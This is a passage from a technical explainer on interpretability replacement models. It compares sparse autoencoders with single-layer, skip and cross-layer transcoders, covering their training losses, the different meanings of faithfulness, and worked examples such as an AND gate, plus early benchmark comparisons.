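# Reconstructing activations versus reconstructing computation in interpretability replacement models

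## Features, replacement models and the meaning of faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the calculations inside it. The network's own parts are considered hard to interpret, so since about 2023 many researchers have trained a second, more readable network to imitate one piece of the original, and then studied the parts of the imitation. A replacement model is the original network with such substitutes in place of some of its pieces, usually all of its MLP layers (described below).

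There are two main ways to train the substitute. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it, and learns to reproduce that vector. A transcoder takes a layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output, so it imitates part of the network's computation rather than its activations at one point. It is not obvious whether this difference makes transcoders work more like the original network, and the answer depends on what one means by a faithful substitute.

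### Inside a transformer layer

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict which token comes next. They are usually transformers, which keep a long vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream begins as a vector that stands for the token. Each layer then adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. No processing happens in the stream. Layers "read" from it by taking weighted sums of its entries and "write" to it by addition, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

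Layers come in pairs, and the attention layer in each pair moves information between tokens. It computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier token, then copies information from their streams according to those weights. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicts the next word at "of", and information about Jordan can reach that position only through attention.

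The second layer of the pair is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at that token. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through the nonlinear function $\sigma$, for example ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. It then adds its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, scaled by the result. Without $\sigma$ the whole layer would collapse into a single matrix and there would be little to explain. With it, the effect of one input depends on what else is present.

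An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers. The stream therefore has to carry a lot of information in relatively few dimensions.

### Why researchers moved away from single neurons

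Neurons seem like the natural units to study because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The standard explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, and one active concept looks like faint traces of its neighbours. If each concept is rare, though, neighbours seldom appear together, and a nonlinearity can filter out the traces. They trained a tiny network to represent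 five concepts in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important concepts when all five were common, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rare.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two concepts stored in one dimension. Each concept, $f_1$ and $f_2$, is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the right answer except when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000, and this readout recovers about 99% of each concept's variance. The best linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the concepts are.

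Two recent papers question how far neurons deserve their poor reputation as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. By this test, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

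Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped publish the early evidence for polysemantic neurons, makes the boldest version of this argument. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) attributes that evidence to weak tools and flaws in old architectures. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as one function, and Cammarata concedes that the exact percentage depends on where one draws that line. In Goodfire's companion study,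 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Sparse dictionaries

SAEs and transcoders were built on the assumption that superposition is real and that someone has to undo it. Both are sparse dictionaries, and they share one form:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

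The entries of $a$ are the activations of the dictionary's features. Here "feature" always means a unit of a learned dictionary, though the literature on superposition also uses the word for whatever concepts the network itself represents. Each feature has an encoder direction, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it writes to the output when it fires. The target for $\hat{y}$ is $x$ for an SAE and $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ for a transcoder.

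Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and its target, plus a sparsity penalty that grows as features activate. Some versions cap the number of active features instead. The dictionary has far more features than the vector has dimensions, and without a penalty or cap it could match the target almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, in combinations nobody could interpret. With one, it uses only a few features for each token, and researchers hope that each represents something a person can name.

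Transcoders make it easier to trace how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who were among the researchers to introduce transcoders in 2024, observe that an SAE feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing the effect between SAE features therefore requires going through all of those neurons. A transcoder replaces the neurons, so features before and after the layer connect directly.

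### Knowing what a layer wrote, and knowing why

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies an 18-layer model that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Suppose someone trains an SAE on the output of one of the model's later MLP layers and finds a "basketball" feature active at the last word. The feature shows that the layer's output contains "basketball", but not which inputs made the layer write it. The layer may have needed only "Michael Jordan" in the residual stream, or it may also have needed the signal that the answer should be a sport. Or an earlier layer may have already written "basketball", and this one only amplified it. The same SAE feature could be equally active in all three cases.

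The encoder direction of a transcoder's "basketball" feature lies in the space of the layer's inputs, so it determines which inputs activate the feature. The resulting account of how the layer computes "basketball" may still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues, using transcoders whose features can write to several layers at once, traced two parallel routes to the answer, one from "plays" and "sport" and one from "Michael Jordan". To test this, they suppressed each route in the original model. Suppressing either one had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other route, which is decent evidence that both routes exist in the original model and not just in the replacement.

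Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks the field underestimated how big a step it was to move from reconstructing activations to reconstructing computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that a dictionary describing only activations may be an awkward way to think about the computation, but it won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A dictionary that models computation can be readable and accurate on ordinary text but still be wrong about how the layer gets its results.

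### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers call a substitute faithful in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes they mean low reconstruction error: the substitute's prediction lies close to the true activation. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2},$$

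where $y$ is the true activation, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect copy, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time. The figure means little by itself, because a dictionary can usually lower it by switching on more features. Papers therefore report it next to L0, the average number of features active on a token. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, their best figures were an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

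To measure output match, researchers run the model with the substitute in place and compare its next-token predictions with the original's. KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the original gives token $t$ probability $p(t)$ and the replacement model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero only when they agree completely. Added cross-entropy loss compares the predictions with the actual text instead. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, and the added loss is how much this average rises when the substitute is used. A substitute can have low added loss and still have a large KL divergence if it errs in different places from the original but no more often.

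The crudest measure of output match is how often the two models agree on the most likely token. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts and found 50% agreement for the 10-million-feature dictionary. This measure ignores differences in probability that leave the top token unchanged. If the original model gave "basketball" 65% and "football" 35%, and the replacement model gave them 51% and 49%, the two would count as agreeing, although the KL divergence would be about 0.04.

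Improving a replacement model on one measure may not improve it on another. In a 2025 joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders on the network's final output. This lowered the KL divergence but did not improve the share of influence on the answer that ran through the transcoders' features rather than through leftover error.

Mechanistic faithfulness, the most demanding sense, requires the replacement model to reach its outputs by the same steps as the original. Comparing outputs cannot show this, so Ameisen and colleagues define it by perturbation. They change something inside both models and check whether everything downstream changes in the same way. The most common perturbation is ablation, setting a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average value, and running the rest of the model as before. Ablation also shows how much a part matters.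 Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on every pass, and its loss rose by only 2.9%.

The Jacobian does the same job for very small changes. It is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$, which measures how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. For the basketball layer, we could use it to check whether slightly more "Michael Jordan" in the input yields more "basketball" in the output, and whether slightly more "sport" does.

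Shi and colleagues distinguish substitution that preserves behaviour from mechanistic faithfulness on a six-level scale of claims about features. The first is level four and the second is level six, which requires the account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

### Two programs that sort a list

Olah illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position from the left, while insertion sort takes the numbers in their original order and slots each into place among those already handled. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4. Comparing the returned lists is like measuring reconstruction error, which is zero here. Any larger program that calls the sorting routine will also print the same thing whichever version it uses, so output match is perfect too.

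If we interrupt both algorithms after they have dealt with two positions and overwrite the last number in memory with a 0, we see a difference that comparing their normal outputs could not reveal. Selection sort has already settled its first two places, so it ends with 1, 2, 0, 3. Insertion sort hasn't reached the last number yet, so it ends with 0, 2, 3, 4.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their replacement model so that all its activations and its output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. They warn that this match still "does not guarantee" that the two models use the same mechanisms.

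The analogy with sorting programs makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, as Olah notes. A transcoder has to match the original model layer by layer, with only one nonlinearity per layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would have to be more or less the same program. The constraint weakens when features can write to many layers at once. In a small logical network whose true mechanism was known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows a cross-layer transcoder replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps while preserving the network's behaviour.

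### Why a wrong mechanism matters for safety

Even within one layer, a substitute can match the original's outputs on familiar text while computing them differently. In an invented example, a model refuses dangerous requests, and in all the available text such requests contain a certain technical vocabulary. Let $h$ measure how harmful a request is and $v$ how much of the vocabulary it contains, with $h = v$ throughout this text. The original layer computes its "refuse" signal as $y = v$, but the substitute has learned $y = h$. On every available example, the reconstruction error is zero and the model's answers are the same. Only the Jacobians differ. With the inputs in the order $(h, v)$, the original's is $(0, 1)$ and the substitute's is $(1, 0)$.

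An auditor who reads the substitute will conclude that the model responds to harm, and will predict that it refuses a dangerous request phrased in everyday words. The model won't refuse, because $v$ is zero. Olah has this kind of worry about unfaithful transcoders, since a different mechanism may generalise differently to inputs unlike those used in training. Safety researchers most need the explanation for those inputs, because for familiar ones they can just run the model and see what it does.

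## What each training objective rewards

The substitute in the refusal example had zero reconstruction error but the wrong mechanism. Whether training could produce such a substitute depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes. If two dictionaries have the same loss, the training objective favours neither. If a wrong mechanism has a lower loss than the right one, longer training won't help.

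### Sparse autoencoders

For an activation vector $x$, the usual SAE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

averaged over a large amount of text. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the feature activations, and the researcher picks $\lambda$ to set how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

The sparsity penalty adds up activations instead of counting active features, so it also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. Suppose $x$ lies 3 units along the decoder direction of a single feature, and that direction has length 1. The loss is $(3-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 3 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 3. Training could also halve an activation and double the length of its decoder direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty. Researchers often prevent this by fixing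 the length of the decoder directions. To avoid the shrinkage, some replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

In every version, the squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that an SAE may therefore waste much of its capacity on unimportant features. Shi and colleagues recount one of their cases, in which 593 of an ordinary SAE's features lay near one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, at least after the first token.

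*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, describes the general worry as a difference between features of the activations and features of the model. For example, a model might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and an SAE might have room for four features. Two features are active for each object if the SAE learns "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", but only one is active if it learns a feature for each kind of object. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a feature for each kind of object, even if the model's later layers read colour and shape separately.

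According to the essay's discussion, SAEs won't always combine features like this. If three colours and three shapes were present in every combination, the combined dictionary would need nine active features, while the separate one would need only six. In either case, the sparsity penalty determines whether the SAE combines features, and that penalty doesn't depend on what later layers read.

The SAE loss also doesn't depend on how the layer computed $x$, so two layers that output the same vectors through different computations would yield the same SAE.

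### Following an effect through the neurons

A researcher can still try to work out afterwards why a layer's output features activate, using one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) consider how much a hypothetical input feature for Polish surnames contributes to an output feature.

Let $z$ be the activation of the surname feature and $d$ its decoder direction, and let $e$ be the encoder direction of the output feature. If $z$ rises slightly, the layer's input moves along $d$. Every neuron that is sensitive to this direction responds, and the output feature picks up the total:

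$$\frac{\partial (e \cdot y)}{\partial z} = \sum_{n} (e \cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)\; \sigma'(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot x + b_n)\; (w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot d).$$

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer (3,072 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often use). The weights fix two of the three factors. The middle factor, the slope of neuron $n$, depends on the entire input $x$. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the set of neurons that contribute to the sum changes from token to token.

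For example, suppose a layer has a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_A + z_B - 1)$ from two features, A and B, and $z_A = 0.5$. When B is absent ($z_B = 0$), the neuron is off, and a small change in A has no effect. When $z_B = 1$, the neuron is on, and each extra unit of A adds a unit to the output. The connection from A to the output is therefore 0 on some inputs and 1 on others. Averaging over an even mix gives 0.5, which is wrong for every input in the mix. The zero also holds only for small changes in A, because raising $z_A$ to 2 would turn the neuron on even without B.

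Researchers can multiply this derivative by $z$ to estimate the feature's contribution, or change the feature and rerun the model. Dunefsky and colleagues object that both methods describe only a single input. Researchers can't learn from them whether English surnames would also have activated the output feature, or whether a Polish surname would fail to activate it in some texts.

### The transcoder's factorisation

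Transcoders get around this by changing the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1.$$

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the SAE and transcoder losses differ only in their target. A transcoder has to predict the layer's output from its input using a few active features, so its training depends on what the layer does with its input. This also seems to help it find the vectors the layer writes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP outputs are sums of known vectors, which a transcoder recovered more closely than an SAE trained on the outputs.

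The main attraction is what happens between layers. Suppose every MLP has a transcoder in its place. Feature $i$ in an early layer has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, so it adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and this stays in the stream. Feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_j$. Before its nonlinearity, it takes the weighted sum $e_j \cdot x + b_j$. Since $x$ is itself a sum of everything written so far, we can split this up:

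$$e_j \cdot x + b_j = \sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + e_j \cdot (\text{everything else in the stream}) + b_j.$$

"Everything else" covers the token's starting vector, what the attention layers wrote and the transcoders' constant terms. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is thus

$$a_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $a_i$ depends on the text. The inner product $d_i \cdot e_j$ comes from the transcoders' weights, so it is the same on every input. If the inner product is 0.5 and the surname feature has an activation of 4, the contribution is 2 on any input.

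Transcoders also have a nonlinearity, but Ge and colleagues argue that it is less of a problem than the MLP's because it acts on the features themselves, while the MLP's acts on neurons that stand between the features we care about. With a transcoder, nothing nonlinear happens between one feature writing to the residual stream and the next one reading from it. So if feature $i$ was the main reason feature $j$ fired on one input, we can expect it to make $j$ fire on other inputs too, unless another active feature counteracts it.

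The factorisation gives one feature's contribution to another, but whether the second feature fires depends on all the contributions together and the threshold. In the surname example, if $b_j = -1.5$, the surname feature's contribution of 2 is enough to make feature $j$ fire at 0.5. If another feature contributes $-0.9$, the total falls to $-0.4$ and feature $j$ does not fire, although the surname feature still contributes exactly 2.

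Effects between tokens go through attention heads, which are separate units of the attention layer, each with its own matrix $W_{OV}$ that determines what information it copies. If a head gives the earlier token a weight of $\alpha$, the contribution becomes $\alpha\, a_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i)$. This is still a fixed number multiplied by quantities we can measure on the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the head gave that token this weight.

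The fixed part can be useful without any text. Dunefsky and colleagues computed the inner product between the encoder direction of a feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer and the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the researchers could guess before looking at any examples that the feature fires on surnames, mainly Polish ones.

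All of this is exact for the replacement model. For the original model, it is only as accurate as the transcoders' match to the MLPs, and Shi and colleagues point out that the formula gives no bound on how much an error in that match could distort the result. Ameisen and colleagues also found the fixed weights hard to interpret on their own, partly because many of them reflect interference between features rather than connections that affect the computation.

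### An AND gate

One of the simplest cases in which a transcoder goes wrong involves a layer with one neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where each input is either 0 or 1. The neuron is an AND gate, since it is on only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a transcoder has instead learned a single feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)$ and ignores $x_2$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Original layer | Transcoder |
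|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

An SAE on the layer's output would have one feature that is on when the output is on. It would reconstruct the output correctly in all four rows but would contain nothing about $x_1$ or $x_2$.

The transcoder is wrong on (1, 0). But suppose that the two inputs always occur together in the training text, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever come up. Then the transcoder's error is zero. Its feature is exactly as active as the correct one would be, so the sparsity penalty is the same as well. In fact, for any number $w$, the feature

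$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w\,x_1 + (2-w)\,x_2 - 1\big)$$

gives 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1). The true mechanism is $w = 1$, and the transcoder in the table has $w = 2$. At $w = 3$ the weight on $x_2$ is $-1$, and a researcher reading the transcoder would conclude that $x_2$ suppresses the feature. Every one of these has the same loss. What separates them is the Jacobian, which at (1, 1) is $(w, 2-w)$, and none of the standard losses includes it.

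Two concepts are rarely perfectly correlated in real text. If the combination (1, 0) occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the $w = 2$ transcoder has an average squared error of $p$, plus a penalty of $\lambda p$ for firing when it shouldn't. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens, so a combination that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about 3,000 times. In this example, that should be enough to move training away from $w = 2$, because no part of the loss favors it.

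A sparsity penalty can reward a replacement model for learning features that the original lacks, because a single feature that handles a frequent input is penalized less than several features that each do part of the work. Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learned such a feature although the original layer had nothing like it. Braun and colleagues describe the extreme case for SAEs, a dictionary so large that every data point gets its own feature, which would have no reconstruction error and only one active feature at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises the same possibility for methods that split up a network's weights, and notes that one could construct such a lookup table without looking inside the model.

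### Can a description be wrong about a computation?

An SAE that had become a lookup table would be useless but still a correct list of vectors that occurred, whereas a transcoder that had become one would be a false account of how the layer works. As in Olah's distinction, an SAE describes only what the activations contain, so it can't be wrong about computation. In the AND example, "the output is on" is true for every value of $w$, but a transcoder uses one specific value, which may be wrong.

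I would not conclude from this that SAEs are the safer tool for studying mechanisms.

With SAEs, someone who wants to explain the layer still has to find the mechanism by going through the original neurons. The resulting account is messier than a transcoder's, but it rests on the model's own weights rather than the transcoder's learned ones. This is an advantage at (1, 1), where the derivative through the actual layer is (1, 1), the right answer for that input, while the $w = 2$ transcoder gives (2, 0).

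The Apollo essay also suggests that SAEs can mislead a researcher who finds a "blue square" feature into wrongly assuming that the model uses blue squares as a unit. Olah's claim still holds if read narrowly, since the activations do contain blue squares and the error is in the researcher's inference.

Transcoders have this problem too. One commenter on the essay imagined data lying along a complicated curve and an MLP that rotates the data without using the curve's shape. A transcoder would still learn features for pieces of the curve and map each to its rotated version. The essayists agreed that ordinary transcoders share many of the SAE's weaknesses here, but they consider transcoders a step in the right direction.

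### One step at a time

As Olah suggested with his sorting comparison, matching the model layer by layer, with one nonlinearity per layer, limits the risk that the replacement will use different mechanisms. A per-layer transcoder trains on the true input and output of its layer, so a compensating error in the next layer can't mask an error in its mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues similarly hope that matching every layer's activations and training on varied text will keep their replacement model's mechanisms close to the original's.

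The constraint does not rule out the AND gate, because everything there happens within one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues add that substitutes like transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace, and can perform computations that the original architecture couldn't represent. One nonlinearity applied to 3,000 neurons is a stricter limit than one applied to 100,000 features.

Because the residual stream keeps earlier inputs available, a transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output without reproducing how the layer computes it. Suppose one layer computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the next layer reads $u$ and writes $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. When the second layer runs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are still in the stream, so a transcoder for that layer could compute $v$ from $u$, as the model does, or directly from $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both options need one feature and have the same loss,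 so the training objective doesn't favor either one.

### Adding a skip path

The skip transcoder, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, keeps the same target but adds a direct linear route from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{skip}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2.$$

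The loss has no sparsity penalty because TopK fixes the number of active features, at 32, 64 or 128 in the experiments. $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ starts at the average MLP output, so before training the transcoder outputs this average for every input.

The skip path compensates for the transcoder's limited rank. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. For small changes to the input, a transcoder with 32 active features behaves like a sum of 32 linear maps, each of which reads one direction and writes another, so its Jacobian has rank at most 32. The original MLP may have many more active neurons and a Jacobian of much higher rank, which the features alone would have to approximate with too few directions. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can take over whatever part of the layer's behaviour is roughly the same linear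 map on all inputs. Paulo and colleagues believe that this reduces redundancy among the features and leaves more of them available to model the rest.

The drawback is that part of the computation now has no features to name. In a model as wide as GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix, and the loss does not push any of its entries toward zero. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work and suggest that singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, might help.

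Tracing still works arithmetically. If one skip transcoder lies between features $i$ and $j$, the contribution becomes

$$a_i\; e_j \cdot (I + W_{\text{skip}})\,d_i,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and stands for the part that stays in the stream untouched. The second factor is still fixed, so the factorisation survives. But if most of the effect comes from the $W_{\text{skip}}$ term, all we learn is that the layer passed something along.

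A skip path can also fit the AND gate on some inputs without any feature. The formula $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ is exactly right on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which frees the feature for use elsewhere. But it gives 0.5 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the layer gives 0, because it leaves out the threshold that makes the neuron an AND gate. Since the skip path has no penalty, training can move a neuron's behaviour there if it looks linear on the training text, whether or not it would be linear on other inputs.

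### Writing to several layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens the rule that each layer's output must come from that layer's input. Its features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ is a sum over the layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

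Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The first sum is the reconstruction error of every MLP output. In the second, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder directions concatenated into one vector. Multiplying the activation by this vector's length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoders to compensate. The tanh function is close to its argument near zero and levels off at 1. With $c \lVert W \rVert = 1$, an activation of 0.1 adds about $0.1\lambda$ to the loss, while activations of 3 and 30 both add almost exactly $\lambda$. The penalty on strongly active features is therefore close to $\lambda$ times the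 number of them.

The reason for this design was that neighbouring layers often repeat one another. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features at layer 1. This is a welcome simplification if the layers were only amplifying the same signal. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The CLT's graph omits this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to that model.

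The two-layer example with $u$ and $v$ shows how the loss can favour a shortcut. A faithful CLT would have one feature that writes $u$ and another that reads $u$ and writes $v$. An unfaithful one can use a single first-layer feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, to write both. Reconstruction is perfect either way, but the shortcut has a lower loss because it needs one active feature instead of two. For a per-layer transcoder, the right and wrong mechanisms had equal losses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that training finds such shortcuts in a Boolean network, and the extra decoders add little to the loss.

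More varied text wouldn't expose this error, because the shortcut gives the correct $u$ and $v$ on all four inputs, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). To catch it, we have to set $u$ to zero after the first layer with both inputs on. Then $v$ also drops to zero in the original model but stays at 1 in the CLT.

### Matching only the final output

End-to-end training drops the layer-by-layer targets altogether. Braun and colleagues put an SAE into a model, let the model's remaining layers run on the reconstructed activations, and train the SAE on the result:

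$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the next-token predictions of the altered model and those of the original. The rest of the model stays frozen. The same loss works for transcoders.

Reconstruction error treats all mistakes of the same size alike, though some affect the output far more than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that accurate reconstruction and a close output match sometimes go together but can diverge. If the aim is a replacement model that behaves like the original, training it to match the original's output is the obvious thing to try.

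The problem is that many different internal computations can produce the same output. Braun and colleagues worried that the SAE might learn a feature that exploits something in a later layer that the model normally doesn't use, or uses for another purpose. In the $u$ and $v$ example, suppose that the final prediction depends only on $v$. A substitute for the first layer could write $v$ directly and never write $u$. Without $u$ to read, the second layer would add nothing, and the prediction would still be correct. The training loss for a per-layer transcoder or a CLT would penalize this directly, because the first layer's output is wrong.

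Braun and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty on the activations of later layers,

$$\frac{\beta}{L-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{k} - x^{k} \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the missing $u$ would still be missing from the stream after the second layer, so the penalty would catch it. Their experiments bear out the worry, since without this term the activations in later layers strayed much further from the original's.

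We can rank the objectives by how much of the one-step constraint they keep.

| Objective | What training has to match | What the prediction can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, with or without a skip path | Every MLP output | The true input of that layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Every MLP output | The true input of that layer and of all earlier ones |
| End-to-end, with the penalty on later layers | Later activations and the final output | The substitute's input and all later layers of the model |
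| End-to-end only | The final output | The substitute's input and all later layers of the model |

The order of the two middle rows is open to argument. A CLT must reconstruct every MLP output accurately, but it can take a value from several layers back. Braun and colleagues' combined loss keeps the original later layers, which still compute $v$ from $u$, so only the substitute's own output is free to differ. This may well be more faithful when the model has a single substitute. Once every MLP has a substitute, few original layers remain to constrain the computation, and the CLT's separate target for each layer becomes the stronger constraint.

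## Head-to-head comparisons of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Several groups have trained SAEs and transcoders on the same model and data to compare how well they learn in practice, which the training losses alone don't show. Transcoders usually do at least as well as SAEs, but SAEs did better on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The results are hard to interpret because the two kinds of dictionary are trained for different tasks, and few measures are fair to both.

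### The first comparison

Dunefsky and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders on three models: GPT-2 small, with about 120 million parameters, and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion. For each model, they trained several of each type with different sparsity penalties. They inserted each one into the model, measured the added cross-entropy loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text, and plotted it against L0. On all three models, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs, and the gap seemed to widen with model size.

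The set-up favoured transcoders in one respect. The group lacked the resources to tune the learning rate for both methods, so they tuned it on transcoders and used the same value for SAEs. They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

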